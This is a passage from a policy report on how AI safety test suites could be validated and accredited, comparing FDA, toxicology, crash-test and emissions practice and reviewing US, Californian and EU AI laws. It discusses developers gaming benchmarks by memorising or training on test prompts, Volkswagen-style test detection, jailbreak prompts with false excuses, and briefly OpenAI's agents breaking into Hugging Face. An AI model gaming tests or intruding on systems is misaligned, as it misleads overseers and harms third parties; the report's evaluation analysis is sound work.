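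IFP considers fluoride an exception that animal studies would now catch before any clinical trial. IFP may well be right about the drugs now in development. But the context of use that the FDA announced isn't limited to particular types of drug, so protection against another drug like fluoride depends on those animal studies.

### Reliability and relevance in toxicology

Toxicologists have to predict whether a chemical will, for example, damage people's eyes, and they increasingly do so without live animals. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), usually called Guidance Document 34, to explain how to validate a new method. The document requires separate evidence that the method is reliable and that it is relevant. A method is reliable if the same protocol gives the same results in different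 laboratories and at different times. It is relevant if those results are related to the effect of interest and useful for a particular purpose.

The usual check on reliability is a ring trial, in which several laboratories test the same chemicals without knowing which is which. To check relevance, the developers compare the results with reference data on chemicals with known effects. Independent experts review both, and the OECD may then adopt the method in an official test guideline. One guideline on eye hazards (OECD, 2017) describes a test that measures how much laboratory-grown tissue resembling the human cornea survives contact with a chemical. Member countries have to accept one another's results from methods in a guideline. The developer of a similar tissue can validate it against published performance standards, but countries don't have to accept its results until the OECD has reviewed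 the method and added it to the guideline.

In a ring trial of the violent-crime suite, three testing bodies would run it on the same ten assistants. If one body counted 6 failures for an assistant and another counted 20, the suite would be unreliable, perhaps because its instructions did not specify enough settings. Close agreement would show only that the bodies ran the suite the same way, not that the score was relevant to real requests.

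Relevance is harder to establish because the reference data often come from animals, which are a stand-in for people. In the United States, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) supports the development and acceptance of methods that replace or reduce animal testing. According to a summary by the National Toxicology Program (2025), ICCVAM's *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies* (2024) advises against basing confidence entirely on ring trials or agreement with animal data. It recommends considering the context of use, relevance to the species of interest, technical quality, data integrity and openness, and independent review. AI evaluators have a similar problem when they check a judge against human labels, since people can also be wrong about what would help a criminal.

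A presentation on the National Toxicology Program's website (2023) calls the principles universal, but describes the process in Guidance Document 34 as out of date for computational models and other new technologies. The OECD is now revising the document after 20 years. In the meantime, PharmTech (2026) reports that the FDA may still consider a method in drug development that hasn't been formally validated if it suits the question, and weighs it alongside the other evidence.

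### Crash tests on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a US nonprofit that car insurers fund. It can't ban a car, but it rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives safety awards. Since 1995 it has run a moderate overlap test, in which 40% of a car's front width hits a barrier. By 2012 virtually every car earned a good rating, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. Among the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars, IIHS found that about a quarter were small overlap crashes, in which only the front corner hits something. The impact then largely misses the main structure built to absorb it.

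IIHS therefore added a test in 2012 in which the driver's-side 25% of a vehicle's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. At first, only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% earned a poor one. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers quickly changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

IIHS had chosen to test the driver's side because many cars carry no front passenger. In 2016 its engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crash-tested the passenger side. They measured intrusion, which is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

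| Model | Passenger-side rating | Comparison with the driver's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Similar structure |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Acceptable | Nearly identical structure, but a dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
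| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door's hinge pillar tore off |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Only one of the seven rated good on both sides, but this somewhat overstates how many makers had strengthened only one side. Three of the seven had similar structures on both sides, and IIHS thought the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. The other four had a clear gap between sides. Engineers could see the asymmetry in the RAV4 and the Rogue once they removed the bumper covers. A visual inspection couldn't have found the difference in the Forester and the CX-5, which looked symmetrical, and IIHS suspects that their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side.

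Manufacturers weren't cheating when they focused on the driver's side. David Zuby, then IIHS's chief research officer, said "we encouraged them to do that in the short term". The driver's protection was real, which makes this case milder than the purely test-specific fixes in the effort model described earlier. The results also don't show that passengers became less safe, because they don't include passenger-side crashes of the same models before their redesign. Passengers may only have missed out on an improvement.

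The engineers also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of two of the SUVs, the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned a good rating, even though the RAV4 had done worst in the small overlap test on the passenger side. Becky Mueller, who led the study, explained that manufacturers design many models for the world market, and countries that drive on the left run the moderate overlap test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Two cars are too few to confirm this explanation, and manufacturers had also had two decades to get used to the moderate overlap test, which is easier. Still, the explanation suggests that AI developers will prepare more broadly if several authorities test the same property in different ways.

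IIHS said in June 2016 that it might start rating the passenger side, and it began in October 2017. To win its top award for 2018, a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating. Of the first 13 cars rated, ten were good, one was acceptable and two were marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). No car had a marginal or poor structure, and the most common problem was now inconsistent airbag protection, found in five cars. The comparison with 2016 is imperfect because these were newer midsize cars rather than small SUVs. But Mueller noticed improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for the new test and for another the government was considering. By 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

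IIHS studied frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 to find out whether the driver-side test had saved lives. For each rating, it divided the number of drivers killed by the number of vehicles in police-reported frontal crashes, and adjusted for the type and weight of the vehicle and for who was driving. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable ratings and 5% for marginal ones, so most of the benefit came with an acceptable rating.

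The 12% covers all frontal crashes, because US crash databases don't identify small overlap ones. If a good rating helped only in small overlap crashes, and these caused a quarter of frontal crash deaths, it would have cut deaths in small overlap crashes by nearly half. But IIHS was evaluating its own programme, and the adjustments it lists don't include a vehicle's age or other safety equipment, so some of the 12% may come from other improvements in newer cars. Even so, this is good evidence that a test can remain useful after a whole industry has designed its products to pass it.

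### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

A car's emissions can differ between the laboratory and the road because software controls the engine, whereas its steel is equally strong in both. For decades European authorities measured fuel use and emissions by running cars on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. The carbon dioxide figures affected car taxes in many countries and counted towards manufacturers' legal targets.

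The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with records of how much fuel drivers used. It found that real carbon dioxide emissions from new cars were less than 10% above the official figure in 2001 but around 40% above it by the mid-2010s. Manufacturers had learned to exploit the test's legal tolerances, for example by choosing favourable tyres, and had added technology that saved more fuel in the test than on the road. Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 120. Adjusting for the gaps gives a fall in the real average from roughly 185 to 168, about a third of the official improvement.

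Volkswagen went much further. In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars that they had driven on American roads with portable equipment. Two were Volkswagens that met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect an official test, and switched the emission controls fully on only then. More laboratory tests of the same kind would therefore not have exposed the software. About 482,000 cars in the United States had it, and Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million worldwide did.

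Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a test on public roads, where traffic, weather and driving style vary, as well as the laboratory test. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. For new models from 2020, the maximum was 1.43 times the limit, a margin that mainly allows for the lower precision of portable equipment.

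The European Union also introduced a new laboratory procedure for carbon dioxide in 2017, and required newer cars to carry meters that record fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission reported from these meters that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because drivers charged them far less often than the official calculation assumed. An AI suite can go wrong in the same way if its developers misjudge what users will type, even if the assistant behaves identically in testing and in use.

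### What carries over to AI

The FDA separates the tool from the product, and toxicologists separate reliability from relevance. Both distinctions apply well to AI evaluations. The two fields also define a context of use, much as an AI authority would. The car cases are a warning that developers will improve what a test covers before what it leaves out, even if everyone is honest.

AI assistants can change faster than the products in these other fields. The Forester's marginal passenger-side rating still applied to the 2018 model, so one crash test gave buyers useful information about several years of production. An AI company can replace the model behind an assistant, or change its instructions, overnight. A tool can outlast the products it measures, as bone density has outlasted many drugs, but only if it keeps working on new ones. If an authority took even 12 to 24 months to qualify the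 violent-crime suite, developers would probably have retired most of the assistants tested for the evidence by the time it decided.

Car crashes can also be counted and matched to safety ratings, because police record them and each vehicle's identification number shows its model. Even with these records, a study that compares two equal groups needs about 1,900 deaths in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% difference. To get the same evidence for the violent-crime suite, an authority would need records of a similar number of crimes that investigators had traced to a chatbot, including the model version in each case, and nobody keeps such records.

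Counting usable help in real conversations is easier and would be the equivalent of a fuel meter in the car. How much reviewers would have to read depends on the size of the gap between tests and real use. If an assistant failed on 0.5% of test prompts but 15 times as often in real use, a reviewer who read 200 real requests for help with violent crime would expect to find about 15 failures instead of one. A 40% gap, like the one in carbon dioxide, would mean a failure rate of 0.7% in real use, and reviewers would need about 23,000 test prompts and 23,000 real requests to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With access to real conversations, something as blatant as Volkswagen's software would be fairly easy to catch, but the slower drift that affected the whole car industry would take much more reading to measure.

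A weak spot that the test doesn't cover is also more dangerous in an AI system than in a car, because criminals search for prompts that exploit it. The passenger-side gap affected only the crashes that happened to occur on that side.

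## Do current AI laws and schemes vouch for the test, the tester or the system?

No AI law or scheme in force in December 2026 appears to provide for an authority to recognise one suite as valid for one specific safety claim. The equivalent for cars is a crash test that works the same way for every model and whose results buyers can look up. Recent American laws and bills mostly deal with the tester, setting out who may assess AI developers and leaving the choice of test to the assessor. European law focuses more on the AI system and its maker, while laboratory accreditation comes closer to covering the test itself.

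### Federal licences for verifiers

The main U.S. federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private assessors called independent verification organisations. An AI developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

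The verifier would assess how well the company's policies, monitoring and safeguards address catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain incidents count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, or a biological attack in which the model gave help that wasn't publicly available. The violent-crime suite would be of little use to the verifier, because very few violent crimes hurt more than 50 people.

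A company's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No evaluation suite can measure this directly. A verifier might report that a model failed to answer most questions about making a pathogen, but the verifier would need a much longer argument to conclude that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The bill comes closest to vouching for tests in its rules on licences. Each applicant must submit a plan that lists the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use and explains how it will keep them up to date. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate, including the benchmarks. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks can advise on the decision.

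However, the approval covers a whole plan and belongs to the applicant. If two verifiers proposed the same benchmark, the Under Secretary would judge it twice, once in each plan, and the licensing provisions don't require a published opinion on either. Knowing that a verifier is licensed wouldn't tell a buyer which claims its benchmarks support. The Under Secretary could fix much of this by regulation, because the bill also calls for minimum requirements for assessments. Those could include a validation file for every benchmark in a plan, like the one sketched earlier for the violent-crime suite.

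The government must revoke a verifier's licence on any of several grounds, including a misleading plan, a loss of independence from the AI industry, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. A verifier also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this verification model, sees the flexibility as the bill's main strength. It argues that AI changes too fast for a law to prescribe one testing method, and that competing verifiers will improve their methods if the government can remove those whose work fails in practice. The slow pace of the FDA's qualification programmes supports the first point.

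The second half depends on the government finding out that a verifier's work has failed, and catastrophes are too rare to show that reliably. Suppose a verifier's methods are so weak that each of the five developers it assesses has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. There is still about a 60% chance that none of them causes one in five years, which would make the verifier's record look perfect. A better check is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. The bill doesn't say how often the Under Secretary should use this power.

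Licensing also matters more because the bill largely protects verifiers from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that honestly relied on a bad benchmark would face little risk of liability.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI at NIST and now runs an AI company, calls for powerful systems to be checked consistently against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Results from different developers would then be comparable, which they may not be if each verifier uses its own methods. However, developers can train on a public benchmark. With either approach, somebody still has to check that the benchmark supports the claim.

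One clause of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, the department would have to apply them first and attach the results to its decision. This would give a test a form of official recognition, but the clause doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods or to show that they are valid.

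The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it went to two House committees on 23 July and was still with them in September. The Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote that month, but there is no sign that one took place. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, somebody will have to reintroduce it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Wiblin thinks the Democrats' large gains in November make major action on AI more likely. But President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, and the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives.

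The AI company Anthropic has circulated a different bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence. That would make it easier for new evaluators to start work, but would also remove the only step at which the FRONTIER Act requires an official to examine an evaluator's benchmarks.

### California's verifiers and auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on testers into law. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, covers independent verification organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers AI auditors.

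GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how auditors can apply to be designated as verifiers and how they can lose that status. As in the federal bill, applicants must list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks and identify the methods behind its assessment, employs competent people, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the law requires verifiers to use "credible methodologies", but the text gives no criteria for deciding whether a method is credible.

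An earlier version would have required a new commission to develop standards for the assessments themselves, including a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Under the enacted version, the agency convenes working groups to help identify standards, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. They could still recommend a particular suite, but the law doesn't call for it.

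The law explicitly does not require developers to hire a designated verifier, and the agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. There is no matching disclaimer about tests. A verifier could truthfully advertise that the state designated it after receiving a description of its test suite, and many buyers would probably conclude that the state had approved the suite.

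If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the law also lets the court treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, provided the audit followed a standard identified under the law. If a poisoning victim sued the company in the running example, the company could point to its audit, and the court would have to decide how much a score of 6 out of 1,200 proved. Without a record of what the suite was valid for, each side would need its own experts to argue about its validity.

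AB 1405 is about who may sell audits. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer covered audits. SB 813 defines these as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid relationships that would impair their independence, must give the company a signed report, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The public can report misconduct through the registry. Registration shows buyers that an auditor has accepted these rules, but not whether its tests are any good.

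State agencies may act before these deadlines because Newsom ordered them to fast-track both laws. The same order convened four experts to recommend further changes, and California published their report in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

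UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed verifiers would have to turn the state's standards into testing procedures. A validity argument matters most at this step. A standard might require that an assistant "rarely gives usable help with violent crime". One verifier could test that with 1,200 varied prompts and another with 100 blunt ones, and both could claim to be applying the standard. The state would get the verifiers' unredacted findings, so its officials could at least see the difference.

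The recommendations aren't binding, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would stop states from imposing new audit and verification duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers, but mandatory testing for catastrophic risk probably would not.

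### Europe's rules on measurement

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, which must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(2), which covers how to measure that level, requires the European Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", in cooperation with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. The Commission could meet this duty by funding research or holding workshops. The article doesn't create a procedure for approving a benchmark.

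Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. This resembles the FDA's practice, except that the provider sets the thresholds. For most high-risk uses, the provider also assesses for itself whether the system complies.

The Act could still lead to something like an accredited suite through the harmonised standards that European standards bodies are writing for it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. If a standard specified a set of test items and a pass mark, passing would carry official weight throughout the EU. I doubt the first standards will be so specific, because they have to apply to uses as different as exam marking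 and credit scoring. They are more likely to set out how providers should choose and justify a test.

These standards were late, which was a large part of the case for delaying the rules. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, which concerns the organisation rather than the test. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

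A general-purpose chat assistant isn't automatically a high-risk system, but separate rules apply to the models behind the most capable assistants. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how companies can show they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result should be scientifically sound within the test and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside it, and others should be able to obtain it again.

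Of the official documents discussed here, the code comes closest to requiring a validity argument. What it calls internal validity covers much of Kane's scoring step, including contamination, and its external validity is close to his extrapolation step. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. But it contains no list of approved suites, and each developer makes the case for its own evaluations. The EU's AI Office can question that case, but even if satisfied, it would be judging only that developer's compliance, so another company using the same suite would have to make the case again.

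### What laboratory accreditation asks of a test method

Laboratories that test drinking water or children's toys often hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. National accreditation bodies send assessors to check that a laboratory is competent and impartial. Strictly speaking, these bodies accredit the tester, but each accreditation lists the kinds of test it covers, and the assessors examine the laboratory's methods as well as its staff and equipment.

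The standard's requirements depend on where a method comes from. If a laboratory uses an established standard method for its intended purpose, it has to verify that it can carry out the method properly. If it has developed its own method, or changed a standard one, it has to validate the method for the intended use. Among the techniques that the standard suggests, several would suit the violent-crime suite:

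- Run the method on reference materials. For the suite, these would be answers that experts have already classified as usable help or not.
- Change one condition at a time and see whether the result moves, for instance by varying the model's settings or the wording of the judge's rubric.
- Compare results with those from another validated method or from other laboratories.

The laboratory must then record the procedure, the requirements it set, the results and a statement that the method is fit for its intended use. When it declares that a product passes or fails, it must document its decision rule and account for the risk of a wrong decision. An assessor should therefore object to a pass mark as lenient as 11 failures in 1,200.

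An accredited laboratory with this suite on its list would have much of what this report means by an accredited suite, but two gaps would remain. The recognition would belong to that laboratory, so another one using the same prompts would need its own. The larger gap is in the words "intended use". A laboratory could define its method as determining what share of these 1,200 prompts gets usable help from an assistant, and validate it thoroughly without looking at any real conversations. The certificate would be accurate, but a buyer would still not know whether the score reflects what happens when customers use the assistant. To close this gap, whoever commissions the test would have to write the safety claim and context of use into the requirements.

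No national accreditation body seems to have applied ISO/IEC 17025 to a test of whether a chat assistant refuses dangerous requests. Several accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI systems.

The table sorts the main arrangements, including the Chinese standard described earlier.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | What it vouches for | Who chooses the test |
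| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the House | The verifier, including its plan | The verifier |
| California's SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by 2028 | The verifier | The verifier |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by 2029 | The auditor | The auditor |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 | The system, usually on the provider's own assessment | The provider, guided by future standards |
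| EU code of practice | In use; voluntary | The developer's evaluations and procedures | The developer |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | In use, apparently not for AI refusal tests | The laboratory, for listed tests | The laboratory or its customer |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | In force | The service | The provider writes the questions; the standard sets their topics and the pass marks |

China's standard is the only one that sets a numerical pass mark for an AI safety test, but it has no common set of questions, so it doesn't accredit a suite either.

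### Who pays the verifier?

If the law leaves the choice of test to the verifier, the verifier's independence matters a great deal. AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators and control their access, and often pay them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Bauer-Kahan recalls evaluators telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

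METR's own work shows how hard it is for an evaluator to avoid relying on a developer. In summer 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided this access free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but an organisation that needs so much help from the company it is investigating has a reason to worry about its next investigation.

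OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Transluce's task is the most relevant to accreditation because it will assess tests, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for gaps and possible improvements. It has no official authority to recognise a test as valid, and OpenAI decides how long the arrangement lasts.

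Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares this market with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. A rating agency stricter than its competitors risked losing customers, so every agency had a reason to be lenient.

AI developers could shop for a test as well as a tester. Suppose five licensed verifiers each have their own suite, and a company's assistant would pass only one of the suites. If the company knows which one and can choose its verifier, the assistant will pass. If someone else assigns the verifier at random, the assistant has a one-in-five chance of passing. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have very few possible customers, because only the largest developers have to hire one. A verifier that annoyed one of these developers might lose a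 quarter of its income, whereas rating agencies had many bond sellers as customers.

The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this. A verifier would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad one. The verifier would also have a legal right to timely access to the records, staff and systems it needs, which would largely remove the worry about being let back in. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill leaves detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. California's SB 813 likewise allows a company to pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

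### A clearinghouse for audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh, proposes to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, assign one to each audit and oversee their work. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh would rather build on private auditors than have a government agency do all the testing, because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent and less expert.

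Anthropic has endorsed pooling money to pay evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio, and California's expert panel recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. In a 2026 letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators instead asked developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Each group would then know that another might find what it leaves out.

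Assigning auditors would stop companies from shopping for an easy test, but it wouldn't improve the test. In the example with five verifiers, at least one suite gives the wrong answer about the assistant, and random assignment only changes how often the company benefits or suffers from that error. The clearinghouse would be well placed to notice the disagreement. It could occasionally send two auditors to the same company without telling either about the other, and ask for an explanation if one found 3 failures and the other found 30. The proposal's four main recommendations don't cover approval of the tests themselves, and the "minimum benchmarks" the proposal mentions are requirements for auditors.

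The fee scheme is also weak because joining is voluntary. A company that expected an embarrassing audit could decline to join unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required it to.

New York has tried a more direct solution by paying for the testing itself. In November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched a programme at Binghamton University that involves more than 80 scientists and uses a publicly supported computing centre. The programme doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that it can study only what the companies disclose publicly. The evaluators at OpenAI can see unreleased models, but only while OpenAI agrees to it. A public tester would need a legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, to have both independence and access to unreleased models.

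### Does a legal duty produce minimum compliance?

Even an independent verifier may be less useful if companies treat the assessment as a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do as little as they can when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. A company that seeks an assessment to find problems is more likely to share awkward evidence and fix what the assessor finds.

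Bauer-Kahan has nearly the opposite worry, that companies will test voluntarily to reassure the public without really wanting to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. To address the same problem, Siegel Singh proposes that evaluators publish their work so that other evaluators can judge its quality. A superficial assessment would then damage the evaluator's reputation, whether or not the law required it.

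O'Shaughnessy is probably right about how companies behave, but the crash tests suggest that the law isn't the main cause. Some manufacturers strengthened only the side that IIHS tested, although its ratings have no legal force. Companies do the minimum whenever a particular result brings a reward, even one from customers.

How much harm this does depends on what the minimum is. If a law requires only that a developer obtain an assessment, the developer can hire the cheapest verifier with the easiest suite. If the law requires a pass on a suite that supports a claim of fewer than 1 in 100, a company that does the minimum has still provided useful evidence. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two. It requires the verifier to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, but verifiers may apply different standards.

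SB 813 does not require audits, so developers cannot treat them as a legal duty to be met with minimum compliance. It relies on developers wanting an audit, partly because the audit could provide evidence in court. A company preparing for a lawsuit will want a clean report more than a list of problems, since the victim's lawyers might also obtain the list.

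## Which safeguards keep an accredited test informative?

A company that wants a clean report has a reason to learn the test as well as to improve its product. It might memorise the prompts, or take the test so often that it can work out what to change from the scores alone. Preventing memorisation does little to limit repeated attempts, so an accredited suite needs several safeguards, and each has a drawback.

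### Hiding the prompts

The most direct defence is a sequestered test set, whose items only the testing body holds and runs. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the risk of using public test sets instead by training small versions of old language models, such as GPT-2, directly on them. These models reached top rankings on HELM, a prominent open benchmark, although they generalised poorly.

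NIST has long used hidden data to test face recognition. Companies send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) warns that if the software tries to contact a server, NIST will stop all of the company's tests and delete its reports.

In July 2026 NIST launched a broader programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, each with a task, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with uncertainty measures. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. The first tasks listed on the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics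 and public safety, so none of them tests whether an assistant refuses dangerous requests. In its *FAQs*, NIST also tells readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and states that its reports endorse no product. AITE's unpublished datasets protect its scores from contamination, but someone other than NIST has to argue that a score supports a safety claim.

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark that did best on BenchRisk's longevity scores, is much closer to the violent-crime suite. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of English prompts that MLCommons drew at random from the same pool. Each set has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, including violent crime. Developers can get the practice set, but the official set stays hidden. Some prompts are blunt, and others include a misleading excuse, such as a claim that the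 user is an AI safety researcher.

Because the practice and official prompts come from one pool, a system that has memorised the practice prompts should do noticeably better on them than on the official ones. MLCommons does not appear to have published this comparison for any system, but it would be useful. If a system failed on 0.5% of the official prompts and 0.25% of the practice prompts, comparing the full sets would have nearly a 90% chance of revealing the gap, while comparing only the violent-crime prompts would have about a 15% chance.

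A gap of zero would not rule out overfitting to the suppliers' prompts, though. MLCommons offers the practice test for "iterative in-house alignment" to the benchmark, so it expects developers to tune their systems with it. The same three suppliers wrote the prompts in both sets, and MLCommons let them write some prompts as variants of others. An assistant that had learned these suppliers' habits would do equally well on both sets but could do worse with real users. Detecting this would require prompts from other sources.

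Most of AILuminate's grades compare a system with a reference instead of a fixed pass mark. The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring small open models. A system is Very Good if its rate of unsafe answers is at most half the reference's, and Poor if its rate is at least three times the reference's. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold, which is unsafe answers to at most 0.1% of prompts. A system's grade can therefore change even if the system doesn't. For example, an assistant that gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts is Very Good when the reference's rate is 2%, but Fair if the reference improves to 0.5%.

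Relative grades push developers to keep improving, but they can't support a fixed claim such as "fewer than 1 in 100 answers are unsafe". The hidden violent-crime prompts could come close to supporting one. With 1,000 of them, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers would stay below 1% if at most 4 answers were unsafe, before any allowance for the judge's errors. That allowance matters because Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge the largest source of error they have observed.

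### Prompts on the developer's own servers

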